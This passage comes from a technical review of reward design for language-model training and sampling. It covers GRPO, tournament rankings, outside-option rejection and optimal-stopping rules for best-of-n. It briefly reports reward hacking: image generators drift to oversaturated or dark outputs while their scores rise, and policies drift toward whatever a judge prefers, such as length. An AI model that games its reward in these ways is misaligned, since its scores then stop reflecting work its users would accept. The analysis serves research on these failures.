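Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted win probabilities with how often the judge preferred the answers. The two agreed up to a predicted probability of about 0.8 and agreed less well above it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 0.8 is a lead of only 1.4 points. If other reward models are similar, the score increases in the last two columns of the table may not reflect better work. A ceiling protects against rewarding those increases, whether or not the client would have been satisfied earlier.

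*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea of good enough. Its reward has an explicit threshold for satisfactory work, with penalties below it and diminishing returns above it. In the version tested, a score s points above the threshold receives a reward of log(s + 1). One more point therefore adds 0.693 to the reward at the threshold, 0.288 at 2 points above it and 0.182 at 4 points above it, but the total still grows without limit.

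They applied this transformation to the harmlessness score and left the helpfulness score alone. In 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, an AI judge found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum. It found the two about equally helpful. Removing the diminishing returns made the model only slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful, so most of the benefit seems to come from penalizing bad outputs. The threshold was a score of 0 on every prompt, but pairwise training doesn't give 0 the same meaning from one prompt to the next.

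A reward can also flatten too early. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains a video generator, compared a raw reward with the same reward passed through the logistic function. The flattened rewards were so close together that training effectively stalled, because the algorithm learns from how far each video's reward is from its group's average. *SHIFT* instead kept the raw reward and capped those differences. *InfAlign* (2024) suggests more generally that no single curve is always best, because the right transformation depends on the starting model, the reward model and how the system selects among outputs after training.

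### The reference is somebody's choice

How well a reference response works as a quality bar depends on the developer who picks it. Wang and colleagues describe it as a setting to tune, and recommend a response that is good, that the model can achieve and that lies where the reward model is informative. Only the first of these criteria concerns the quality of the work, and choosing the 85th percentile doesn't guarantee it. If all 64 sampled answers are unacceptable, so is the one at the 85th percentile. For the experiments that combined helpfulness with harmlessness, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the median or the 75th percentile, although the standard for a helpful answer had not changed.

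Changing the reference's score changes the trained policy, though adding a constant to every score does not. Suppose the starting model writes drafts A, B and C equally often, β is 1, and the reward is Wang and colleagues' logarithm. If the reference scores 3, better than all three drafts, the trained model writes A 62% of the time, B 27% and C 11%, which is close to the result for the raw score. If the reference scores −4, the figures are 33.6%, 33.4% and 33.0%, almost the same as before training. The developer could choose either reference for either client.

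Some references are easier to defend. A refusal is harmless on almost anyone's view, so an answer that beats it on harmlessness is probably harmless enough. A memo that the client has already accepted is also a reasonable choice, but using it as the reference doesn't make the reward level off at the quality she accepts. A draft exactly as good as the memo wins only half its comparisons, and the win rate rises most steeply at that point. To make the reward nearly flat there, the developer would need a reference several points below the quality she accepts.

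## Tournaments and ranking within a group

Developers don't have to choose a reference if they compare the policy's drafts with one another. Several recent methods compare drafts this way for essays, travel plans and research reports, which no program can check. They build on a training algorithm that already measures each draft against the rest of its group.

### Group-relative training step by step

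The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, date it to 2024 and explain that it does away with the critic. The average reward of several drafts takes the place of the critic's prediction of future reward. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of drafts for the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge, a reward model or a program gives each draft a reward.
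3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.
4. The algorithm makes the text of drafts with positive advantages more likely and the text of drafts with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage produces a stronger push. A cap limits how much one round can change the policy, and the usual KL penalty applies.

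Subtracting the mean removes any constant that all the drafts share, so the unknown constant in Bradley-Terry scores does no harm. But it also removes a meaningful zero. Suppose a client grades memos out of 100 and accepts anything above 60. Four unacceptable drafts graded 50, 51, 52 and 53 get the same advantages as four acceptable ones graded 90, 91, 92 and 93. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit as well, so drafts graded 60, 70, 80 and 90 then get the same advantages as either group.

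### A tournament for four drafts

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge's score with a place in a knockout tournament. It trains agents that search, use tools and then write an answer. The judge is a larger AI model that reads the record of the agent's work and its answer, and it sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position.

Suppose the policy writes four drafts of a memo, A, B, C and D, and D is the weakest. It writes B, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token, and it writes the others with some randomness.

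1. **Seeding.** The judge compares A, C and D with the anchor, scoring both drafts each time. The scores put the drafts in the order A, B, C, D.
2. **Elimination.** The top seed meets the bottom seed and the middle two meet, so the strongest drafts don't knock each other out early. A beats D, B beats C, and A then beats B.
3. **Ranking.** A comes first and B second. C and D lost in the same round, so their average scores decide, and C comes third. Counting from 0, the ranks are 0, 1, 2 and 3.
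4. **Reward.** Each draft receives 1 − rank/(N − 1), where N is the number of drafts. The rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.
5. **Normalization.** The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The seeded tournament takes 2(N − 1) comparisons for N drafts. For four drafts that is six, the same as comparing every pair, but for 16 drafts it is 30 instead of 120. Using fewer comparisons seems to reduce performance only slightly. With groups of eight, agents trained on the seeded tournament won 32.5% of comparisons with a baseline, and agents trained on every pair won 32.9%. Agents trained on a double-elimination tournament with random starting positions, which needed as many comparisons as the seeded one, won 30.2%.

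### Four excellent drafts and four useless ones

A four-draft tournament always produces the same advantages, whether the client would accept any of the drafts or reject them all. The winner's advantage is slightly higher in larger groups, at 1.63 for 16 drafts, but it never exceeds 1.73.

| Reward | Rewards for A, B, C and D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament rank | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
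| Pass or fail, all pass | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pass or fail, only D fails | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Pass or fail, all fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Pointwise scores | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Pointwise scores, subtracting only the mean | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 |

If all four drafts pass, the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from. If only D fails, the policy learns to avoid drafts like D, but not to prefer A to C. Ranking has no such ceiling, so it would still favor some passing drafts over others.

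However, a group of four failures also produces advantages of zero, so zeros don't show that the work is good. Jia and colleagues describe a common refinement that drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements. They used it to train an AI judge to pick the better of two texts. Eventually they had to discard more than 95% of the groups, and training became too slow to continue. Yet the judge was right on only 57.5% of test pairs in creative writing.

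Normalization can make an absolute score relative. The pointwise scores in the table were given to each draft on its own, but once the algorithm divides by their spread, they produce exactly the same advantages as the ranks. Subtracting only the mean would make the advantages about 90 times smaller, reflecting how little the drafts differ.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also undo much of the flattening that comes from comparing drafts with a fixed reference. Suppose four drafts score 7, 6, 5 and 4 points above the reference on the Bradley-Terry scale. They beat it 99.9%, 99.8%, 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so further improvement hardly changes the win rate. But after normalization, their advantages are 0.91, 0.68, 0.05 and −1.64. A developer who wants the reward to level off has to leave out the division or treat drafts with nearly equal win rates as tied.

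Large advantages don't always push the policy in a consistent direction. In a group of two, the winner's advantage is 1 and the loser's is −1. If the drafts are equally good and the judge picks at random, these pushes cancel out over many groups. But if the judge picks the longer draft 55% of the time, longer drafts get an average advantage of 0.1, and the policy drifts towards writing longer drafts. Ranking rewards any difference the judge can detect, whether or not the client cares about it, and this incentive fades only as the judge becomes less able to tell the drafts apart.

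### Opponents from the same policy

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator by comparing every pair in a group of eight images. Each image's reward is its win rate, which the algorithm then normalizes. If the judge's choices are consistent, this reward is the same as ArenaRL's, since the best of four drafts wins all three of its comparisons and the next best wins two. The methods differ when the choices are inconsistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have equal win rates and get zero advantage, but a knockout tournament still ranks them.

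Writing-Zero needs fewer comparisons. It picks one draft at random from the group and compares the others with it. A draft scores 1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't, and the algorithm uses these scores as the advantages without normalizing them. Averaged over the three drafts each could be compared with, drafts A, B, C and D would score 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, in the same proportions as the tournament's advantages. If the randomly picked draft is unusually strong or weak, nearly all the others get the same score, so Writing-Zero discards groups in which 13 or more of 16 drafts have the same score.

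Jia and colleagues considered using a good draft from an earlier round as the fixed opponent. They decided against it because the policy would soon outgrow the draft, and comparisons with a weaker opponent could then cause learning to level off. A client who would have been happy with the earlier draft might have welcomed that.

In ArenaRL, the current policy writes what Zhang and colleagues call the "quality anchor", so the anchor's quality changes during training and it isn't a fixed standard either. The tournament doesn't include the strong commercial models that supply the baseline for their tests.

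Because all the opponents come from the same policy, the average reward can't show whether the policy has improved, let alone whether it has improved enough. In ArenaRL, for example, the average rank reward in every group is 0.5 throughout training. To follow progress, Jia and colleagues trained a separate reward model that scored their policy's texts one at a time.

### The argument from bunched scores

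The main argument for ranking is that pointwise scores stop distinguishing between drafts as a policy improves. The drafts become more alike, and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge score the same group of drafts repeatedly, a single draft's scores varied about as much between readings as scores varied between drafts. Dividing by the group's small spread then turns the judge's errors into large advantages.

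Wang and colleagues make the same argument about images in their Pref-GRPO paper and call the result an "illusory advantage". They trained the image generator FLUX.1 on scores from two reward models. Training on one made the images oversaturated, and training on the other made them unnaturally dark even as their scores kept rising. Training on win rates avoided both problems and raised the score on a test of how well images follow their prompts from 61.3 to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best pointwise reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which applies tournaments to long-form writing, likewise argues that relative judgments can be more stable than separate scores.

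Ranking doesn't remove the amplification, though. If four drafts are equally good, the judge's errors alone spread their tournament rewards from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread unless all its rewards are tied, so any benefit must come from putting the drafts in a better order, not from the wider spread of win rates that Wang and colleagues count as an advantage. A judge that sees two drafts together may notice differences that it misses when it scores them separately, and a tournament also has the judge read most drafts several times.

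Writing-Zero provides some support for showing the judge both drafts. Jia and colleagues trained one policy with a pairwise judge, which writes a critique before scoring two texts, and another with a reward model that scores texts singly. The pairwise judge was less accurate on existing pairs of creative texts (57.5% against 64.7%), but the policy trained with it scored 3.84 on an in-house writing test, while the other scored 2.83 and had sometimes produced gibberish. Both judges had learned from human preferences between pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare pairwise rewards with rewards based on an absolute standard.

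It does offer evidence that comparison doesn't always encourage longer work. On average, texts from the policy trained with the pairwise judge were 31% shorter than those from the policy trained with the single-text reward model, and only 3% longer than those from a model trained on examples.

### ArenaRL's results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first on examples and then by tournament. On Open-Travel, their test of travel planning, AI judges preferred its output to the baseline's in 41.8% of comparisons that weren't ties. GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, the same as training on examples alone, and GSPO, a variant that adjusts whole outputs at a time, reached 17.2%.

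On Open-DeepResearch, which tests web research and report writing, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures leave out tasks on which the agent produced no valid answer. ArenaRL produced a valid answer on 99% of tasks and GRPO on 17%. If a missing answer counts as a loss, the win rates are roughly 64% for ArenaRL and 4% for GRPO.

The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair. ArenaRL's training judge read the agent's working as well as its answer, and the test judges scored both, but the training judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the answer. One of the two test judges was also the same model that judged the training tournaments, although Zhang and colleagues found that AI and human evaluations agreed 73.9% of the time.

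*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from many of the same researchers, helps to separate these effects. It extends ArenaRL and tests it against more methods with the same base model and training judge. Its versions of Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO compare only final answers, as GRPO scores only final answers.

| Method | What the judge does in training | Open-Travel win rate | Open-DeepResearch win rate | Valid research answers |
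|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | scores each answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Writing-Zero | compares answers with one random rival | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO | compares every pair of answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | runs a tournament on working and answers | 35.9% | 54.7% | 99% |
| ArenaFlow | runs the same tournament and picks out decisive steps | 55.4% | 69.1% | 99% |

Writing-Zero and Pref-GRPO both did much better than GRPO, so comparison seems to help even when the judge reads only the answers. But comparison also takes more judging. For eight groups of 16 drafts, GRPO called the judge 128 times, ArenaRL 240 times and Pref-GRPO 960 times, so a stricter test would give GRPO the average of several ratings for each draft. ArenaRL's results are lower here than in its original paper because this version wasn't trained on examples first, so the table overstates ArenaFlow's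 lead over ArenaRL at its best.

### Whether bunched scores are a fault

Bunched scores might also be correct. If a judge rates four drafts between 0.87 and 0.90 and the client would accept anything above 0.7, all four are adequate and the differences between them hardly matter, so the update should be small. On this view, the problem is dividing by the spread.

Comparing the spread of scores with the judge's noise can't settle which view is right. If the drafts are equal, all the variation in their scores is noise, but the scores would look much the same if the judge were missing real differences. Repeated side-by-side comparisons would help, since a judge that keeps picking the same winner has probably found a difference, though the client might not care about it.

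For the research agents, the evidence suggests a fault. After GRPO training, most of their attempts ended without an answer, so they can't all have been adequate. An AI judge's high scores may also be too generous.

Human judgments suggest that many differences in writing quality are small. Jia and colleagues asked people to compare texts from a model before and after training with the pairwise judge. People preferred the later text in 47 pairs and the earlier one in 13, and called the other 106 equal. Two drafts from the same policy would presumably be even harder to separate, but a knockout tournament still has to advance one of them.

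None of this shows how many of the drafts a client would have accepted. The 73.9% agreement in the ArenaRL tests was on comparisons with a baseline, not on whether anyone would use the travel plans. A more direct test would be to ask clients to accept or reject a sample of drafts whose scores were close together.

### Losing for not finishing

Many of the research agents in the ArenaRL paper ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, before they wrote an answer. After training on examples, they answered 32% of the test tasks. Tournament training raised this to 99%.

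This is probably because a draft with no answer loses to almost any draft that has one. If each draft has a 32% chance of being finished, about 95% of groups of eight contain at least one finished draft for the policy to learn from. Comparison can therefore reward an agent for finishing.

It is less clear why pointwise scores failed to teach the same lesson. Suppose three finished drafts score 0.85 and an unfinished one scores 0. GRPO then gives the unfinished draft an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than it would get for coming last in a four-draft tournament, so bunching can't explain why GRPO reduced the share of valid answers from 32% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pointwise scores are vulnerable to spurious preferences, such as a preference for length, which might have driven the agents towards their context limit. In the ArenaFlow paper's tests, methods that used pointwise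 scores produced valid answers on 17% to 23% of tasks, compared with 88% to 99% for methods that used comparisons.

Finishing before the context runs out is different from stopping when the work is good enough. The context limit is the same whether a client wants a rough picture of the market or a memo for investors. Once every draft in a group has an answer, finishing no longer helps a draft win, and the ranking rewards whatever else the judge prefers. In one travel-planning task that Zhang and colleagues print in full, the agent used its tools five times before tournament training and eight times after, looking up more of the sights along the route. The extra searches may have been worthwhile, and a single example doesn't establish a trend.

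The agents' instructions also influence when they stop. ArenaFlow's research agents are told to search until every step of their plan has enough information, or until they approach a maximum number of rounds. The judge is told to mark down redundant searches, which slightly discourages extra work. These instructions make it hard to tell whether the ranking alone explains when the agents stop.

ArenaFlow could in principle distinguish useful work from unnecessary work, because its judge identifies the steps that decided each win. When a draft has a positive advantage, those steps can receive up to twice that advantage. The judge also turns successful strategies into short written notes, called skills, which the system gives to the agent on similar tasks. One travel skill is to check that the total cost is within budget and that the lodging is within a kilometre of the sights. Such notes can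 supply pass marks that the rank reward lacks, but they record what helped one draft beat another, and a client might be satisfied with less.

Every step in a winning draft receives the draft's full advantage, even if the step contributed nothing. In one ArenaFlow example, an agent preparing a business plan for smart anchor bolts wrote that it had completed all its planned research, then searched for a report template before writing the plan. If a draft like that won a training tournament, the algorithm would reinforce the extra search along with the other steps.

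## Best-of-n selection and when to stop sampling

Best-of-n sampling takes n drafts from a trained policy and keeps the one that scores highest, which improves the output without further training. It always returns a draft, so if all 32 drafts of a market memo get the size of the market wrong, the client still receives the highest-scoring one.

The highest score doesn't show whether the winning draft is good enough, because pairwise preferences determine scores only up to an added constant. The score alone also doesn't show whether another draft would be worth generating, and developers usually fix n in advance. They could better decide when to stop if they knew whether a judge would reject every draft so far, or whether the likely improvement from another draft would justify the extra computation.

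### Letting judges reject every draft

Rho and Lee change the judges' task by showing them one or more responses to a prompt and letting them pick one or reject them all. Economists who model consumer choice call rejecting every response an outside option, as when a shopper leaves without buying anything.

In their model, each response has a value q, and rejecting everything has a value C, which depends on the prompt. A judge adds a random error to each value and chooses whichever total is highest. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of picking response i out of J responses is

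P(i) = exp(q_i) / (exp(C) + exp(q_1) + … + exp(q_J))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(C) gives

P(i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J)), where R_i = q_i − C

The 1 belongs to the outside option, whose score is now zero, since exp(0) = 1. The probability of rejecting everything is 1 divided by the same sum, and therefore

R_i = log(P(i) / P(reject))

Judges' choices determine both probabilities, so the scores have no free constant. A positive score means that a judge who saw only that response would accept it more than half the time. The ranking of the responses stays the same.

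The outside option distinguishes the two clients, who have the same tastes but different standards. In the example below, draft A is one point better than draft B for both.

| Client | Score of A | Score of B | Picks A | Picks B | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a rough picture | 3 | 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Is writing to investors | −1 | −2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

When either client picks a draft, she picks A 73% of the time, and the clients differ only in their rejections. However, the model ties C to the prompt, so if both clients typed the same request without saying what the memo was for, a reward model would set the same bar for both, somewhere between their own.

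The assumption of independent errors also leads to wrong predictions when drafts are similar, as drafts from a single policy often are. Suppose a judge would accept a draft half the time. If she sees two nearly identical copies of it, she should still reject both about half the time, but the formula predicts that she will do so only a third of the time. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation and say that similar alternatives would need a richer model.

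### Rejections that developers threw away

A developer who collects rejections has to keep them in their natural proportion. Suppose judges reject both responses 10% of the time and pick each response 45% of the time. If the developer resamples the data until the three outcomes are equally common, every fitted score will be too low by log(0.45/0.10), or 1.5 points. A response with a true score of 1 then looks unacceptable. Rho and Lee give the general formula for this error and suggest treating the rejection rate as information about the policy. A high rate means the policy needs more training. If judges almost never reject anything, ordinary pairwise data may be enough.

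Some developers have let annotators reject both responses, then discarded those judgments. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset six degrees of preference and a seventh option, "Neither response is valid". They left out an option for equally good responses because they wanted annotators to look for small differences. They then excluded the "neither" annotations. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five annotations for each pair of responses and removed every pair for which any annotator had chosen "neither". More than 40,000 pairs remained.

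Removing these pairs makes sense if the only aim is to rank responses, but it leaves the reward model with less training data on prompts where models fail badly, which is where a warning would be most useful in best-of-n selection. Keeping the label would have helped identify only very bad responses, though. HelpSteer2's annotators were supposed to use it when both responses were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless, and a client may reject a memo that is much better than that.

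### Why more drafts can mean more mistakes

A reward model with a meaningful zero can still make mistakes. Rho and Lee call it a false acceptance when the winning draft has a positive estimated score but a true score below zero. On a hard prompt, where the policy rarely writes anything acceptable, each extra draft is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one, which best-of-n then selects because it has the highest score.

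The table gives the probability of a false acceptance under the simplifying assumptions that the reward model gives a positive score to 5% of unacceptable drafts and that an acceptable draft always outscores an unacceptable one.

| Share of drafts that are acceptable | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 31% | 58% | 36% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14% | 3% | almost 0% |

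To argue for the increase, Rho and Lee hold the number of acceptable drafts fixed and add an unacceptable one. If an overrated draft was already winning, it either still wins or loses to the new draft, whose score is even more inflated, so the probability of a false acceptance can't fall. Drawing more drafts can reduce that probability only by making an acceptable draft more likely to turn up, which happens slowly on hard prompts.

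They treat this second effect as negligible, which is reasonable only while n is small compared with the number of drafts it takes, on average, to get a good one. If 1% of drafts are acceptable, the probability in the table peaks at about 36 drafts and then declines. If the policy never writes an acceptable draft, the probability never declines, and a larger n only makes the system more likely to be confidently wrong.

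### Sampling in small batches

Rho and Lee's remedy, which they call best of mini-N in-loop, splits the drafts into batches and checks after each one whether to continue:

1. The system draws a batch, for example 16 drafts out of a total budget of 32, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system compares the best draft so far with a threshold.
3. If the draft's score is above the threshold, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise it draws the next batch and keeps the earlier drafts in the running.
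4. If no draft has passed when the budget runs out, the system returns the best one anyway or declines to answer. A customer service system could pass the question to a person.

With a threshold of zero, the system stops after the first batch that contains a draft that appears acceptable. This saves time but doesn't reduce false acceptances. To reduce them, the threshold has to rise with the number of drafts, because luck contributes more to the best of 32 scores than to a single score.

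To set thresholds, Rho and Lee generated 150 drafts for each of 500 prompts and kept the prompts on which the policy almost always seemed to fail. Their statistical test kept a prompt only if at most one of its 150 drafts had a positive score. They chose each threshold so that the best of N drafts on these hard prompts would exceed it as rarely as a single draft exceeds zero. If F(t) is the share of scores on hard prompts that are no higher than t, the threshold t_N solves F(t_N)^N = F(0). For example, if 99% of single drafts score below zero, the threshold for 16 drafts is the 99.94th percentile of the scores. The thresholds in their experiment were 0.26 for four drafts, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

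This procedure has a weakness, which is that the reward model itself identifies the hard prompts. If it overrates 5% of the bad responses to a prompt, about seven of the 150 get positive scores and the prompt doesn't count as hard. The thresholds then don't reflect the prompts on which the reward model is most often wrong.

### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested this on a very small scale. They trained Gemma 3 270M, Google's 270-million-parameter model, on 10,000 positive film reviews so that it would continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. They then gave it the openings of negative reviews. In place of human judges, they used a sentiment classifier, which estimated how positive each continuation was on a scale from −1 to 1. Any score above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate a judgment, they added random errors to the scores of two continuations and to an outside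 option worth zero, then recorded which was highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

On 1,000 test prompts, false acceptances rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32 drafts, even though the average true score of the chosen drafts also rose. Using two batches of 16 with the raised thresholds cut false acceptances to 63 and lowered the average true score only from 0.486 to 0.466.

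Rho and Lee's detailed counts show what was lost by raising the thresholds. The counts add up to 2,000 for each method, although the paper reports 1,000 test prompts. The top row of the table follows from the second row, since best-of-n without a check releases everything.

| Method | Unacceptable, released | Unacceptable, withheld | Acceptable, released | Acceptable, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
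| Best of 32, no check | 387 | 0 | 1,613 | 0 |
| Best of 32, score must exceed zero | 210 | 177 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 192 | 1,510 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, raised thresholds | 63 | 336 | 1,053 | 548 |

A check at zero already withholds nearly half of the unacceptable drafts and fewer than 5% of the acceptable ones. Without an outside option, the developer wouldn't know where to put this check. Raising the thresholds prevents another 147 false acceptances but releases 486 fewer acceptable drafts, or about three for every false acceptance prevented. The higher thresholds may be worthwhile for medical information but are probably too strict for routine summaries.

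The small drop in the average true score doesn't reflect this loss. The average presumably includes the drafts the system would have withheld, since leaving out mostly weak drafts should have raised the average.

With a threshold of zero, stopping early cut the average time from 7.98 seconds for a single batch of 32 to 6.16 seconds for two batches of 16, while false acceptances rose only from 210 to 225.

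The increase in false acceptances should carry over to larger systems, because it requires only a fallible reward model and prompts on which good drafts are rare. The size of the improvement may not carry over, because the simulated judges followed exactly the formula that the reward model was fitted to, and real judges won't. The simulated judges were also so erratic that, when shown only a draft with the maximum score of 1, they would have rejected it 27% of the time.

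The experiment also did not test Rho and Lee's most interesting claim, that people demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one and that the reward model can learn such differences from the prompt. In the film-review task, the threshold was a sentiment score of zero for every prompt. Rho and Lee also did not compare the outside option with the simpler method of asking judges to accept or reject one draft at a time.

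### Stopping when each draft has a price

A system can also decide when to stop sampling without knowing how good a result the client requires. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a searcher facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside and a fee for opening it. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price, which is the value of her best reward so far at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the fee. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

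Drafts from one model are like identical boxes, and Weitzman notes that the stopping rule for identical boxes was already well known. Suppose rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best draft so far has a reward of g. Another draft beats it with probability 1 − g, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − g)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, (1 − g)²/2. If each draft costs c, the searcher should stop at the level where

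(1 − g)²/2 = c, or g = 1 − √(2c)

*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, derives this result and shows that the rule is the same whether or not the searcher can go back to an earlier draft.

| Cost per draft | Stop at | Average number of drafts | Average reward of the draft kept | Average reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
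| 0 | 1 | no limit | – | – |

If drafts are free, the searcher never stops, because the next one might always be better. If drafts have any positive cost, she eventually stops. She also does better than a developer who fixes n in advance. At a cost of 0.02 per draft, she averages 0.80 after costs, while the developer averages 0.74 with the best fixed n, which is six.

Adding 10 to every reward raises the stopping level from 0.8 to 10.8, so the searcher stops at the same draft as before. If every reward is instead multiplied by 10 and the penalty per draft stays at 0.02, she stops only at 9.37 or higher out of 10 and needs about 16 drafts on average. Stopping therefore requires a penalty for work in units of reward, like the hourly penalty on the memo, but not a meaningful zero or an acceptance bar. The program that runs the sampling applies the rule, so the rule works even if the policy would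 keep revising a single draft forever.

The draft the searcher keeps may still be unacceptable. At a cost of 0.02 per draft, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1. A client who needs 0.95 will reject the result of three out of four searches. If she needs only 0.3, the search still takes five drafts on average, when one or two would have been enough.

Weitzman's model can include a fallback, a reward the searcher can collect without opening any box, such as keeping her present job or not buying the product. With a fallback of 0.85 and a cost of 0.02, she shouldn't sample at all. But the fallback has to be on the same scale as the other rewards. If a developer adds 10 to the drafts' scores and not to the fallback, the searcher starts sampling when she should have kept the fallback. The unknown constant therefore matters again when the system has a fallback such as declining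 to answer.

The reservation price depends only on rewards above it. The searcher can discard bad drafts, so it doesn't matter whether they are mediocre or terrible. For the same reason, it is often best to try risky options first. In one of Weitzman's examples, a research department should try a technology with a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing before one that is certain to save either 55 or 100, although the safer technology is worth more on its own. This assumes that opening a box reveals its true reward. A reward model only estimates the reward, and an erratic model that writes many terrible drafts gives the reward model more chances to overrate one.

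### Stopping rules for language models

Weitzman's searcher knows how likely each reward is before she starts, whereas a developer has to estimate this from the drafts. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) begin with a minimum number of drafts, fit a curve to the better half of the scores and calculate the reservation price from it. They estimate the price on the high side so that an unlucky start doesn't end the search too soon.

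A single price also can't suit every prompt if scores vary much more on some prompts than on others. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score into an acceptance rate. They define κ as the 99th percentile of the scores that the model's own drafts would get on the same prompt. A draft with score v then has an acceptance rate of 2σ(v − κ), capped at 1. The rate is 1 for a draft at κ and 0.54 for a draft one point below it. The free constant cancels in v − κ.

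The acceptance rate is meant to approximate the probability that a user accepts the draft, but it depends only on how the draft compares with the model's other drafts. Even if the model can't write an acceptable memo for some client, its 99th-percentile memo has an acceptance rate of 1.

They tested the method with 200 prompts, four language models of seven to nine billion parameters and two reward models. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the stopping rule needed 15% to 35% fewer drafts than a fixed n with the same average acceptance rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods used the same average number of drafts, the stopping rule found the higher-scoring draft in over 54% of comparisons for most of the prices tested, counting ties as half. Reward models supplied all the scores, so the results don't show whether people would be satisfied with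 the drafts.

Writing drafts one at a time is slower than writing them in parallel, which a server can often do. Weitzman listed parallel search among his model's omissions. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow up to two batches and include waiting time in the penalty for sampling. After the first batch, their method uses the best score and the time the batch took, which helps predict how long another would take. It draws a second batch only if the expected gain exceeds the predicted penalty.

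Jacobson and colleagues point out that subtracting a penalty for each draft from a raw Bradley-Terry score has no clear meaning, since scores on different prompts aren't comparable. They replace each score with the probability that the draft would beat a fresh draft from the same model. Without ties, these win rates are always spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the uniform example describes them exactly. With a penalty of 0.02 per draft, sampling stops once a draft is better than 80% of what the model would write for that prompt.

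If the best draft in the first batch has a win rate of u, a second batch of N drafts is expected to raise it by

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With N = 1, this is (1 − u)²/2. If u is 0.9, ten more drafts bring an expected gain of 0.038. If we deduct 0.02 for computing and 0.01 for the wait, the second batch is still worth drawing. On a busy server, the deduction for the wait might be 0.03, which would exceed the remaining gain and make the batch not worth drawing.

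Because drafts are measured against the model's own output, the price per draft also determines, by itself, how many drafts the system samples on average. If the system knew the distribution of scores and drew one draft at a time at a price of 0.02 each, it would need five drafts on average for every prompt, whether most of the model's drafts were acceptable or none were. Developers don't have to base the price on what the client would pay. Jacobson and colleagues describe another recent method that sets the price to reach a target average number of drafts.

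Jacobson and colleagues tested their method on stored reward scores and simulated waiting times. When waiting carried no penalty, the method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10% less computation. With perfect knowledge of how the scores were distributed, it would have saved 25%. Under their higher penalty for waiting, the saving depended on the server. It was zero when a large batch took no longer than a small one, and 28% when the time grew in proportion to batch size. In the proportional case, a version that ignored the first batch's time saved about 10%. The study didn't test the method on a working server, and the researchers disclose that they used AI tools to write most of the simulation code and didn't review every line.

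### A price and a bar together

Weitzman also considers a box that contains a fixed reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its reservation price is R − c/p. Suppose an acceptable memo is worth 1 to the client, an unacceptable one is worth nothing, and each draft costs 0.02. If 70% of drafts are acceptable, the reservation price is 0.97. The first acceptable draft is worth more than that, so the search ends there. If only 1% are acceptable, the reservation price is −1. This is worse than having no memo, so the system shouldn't write any drafts.

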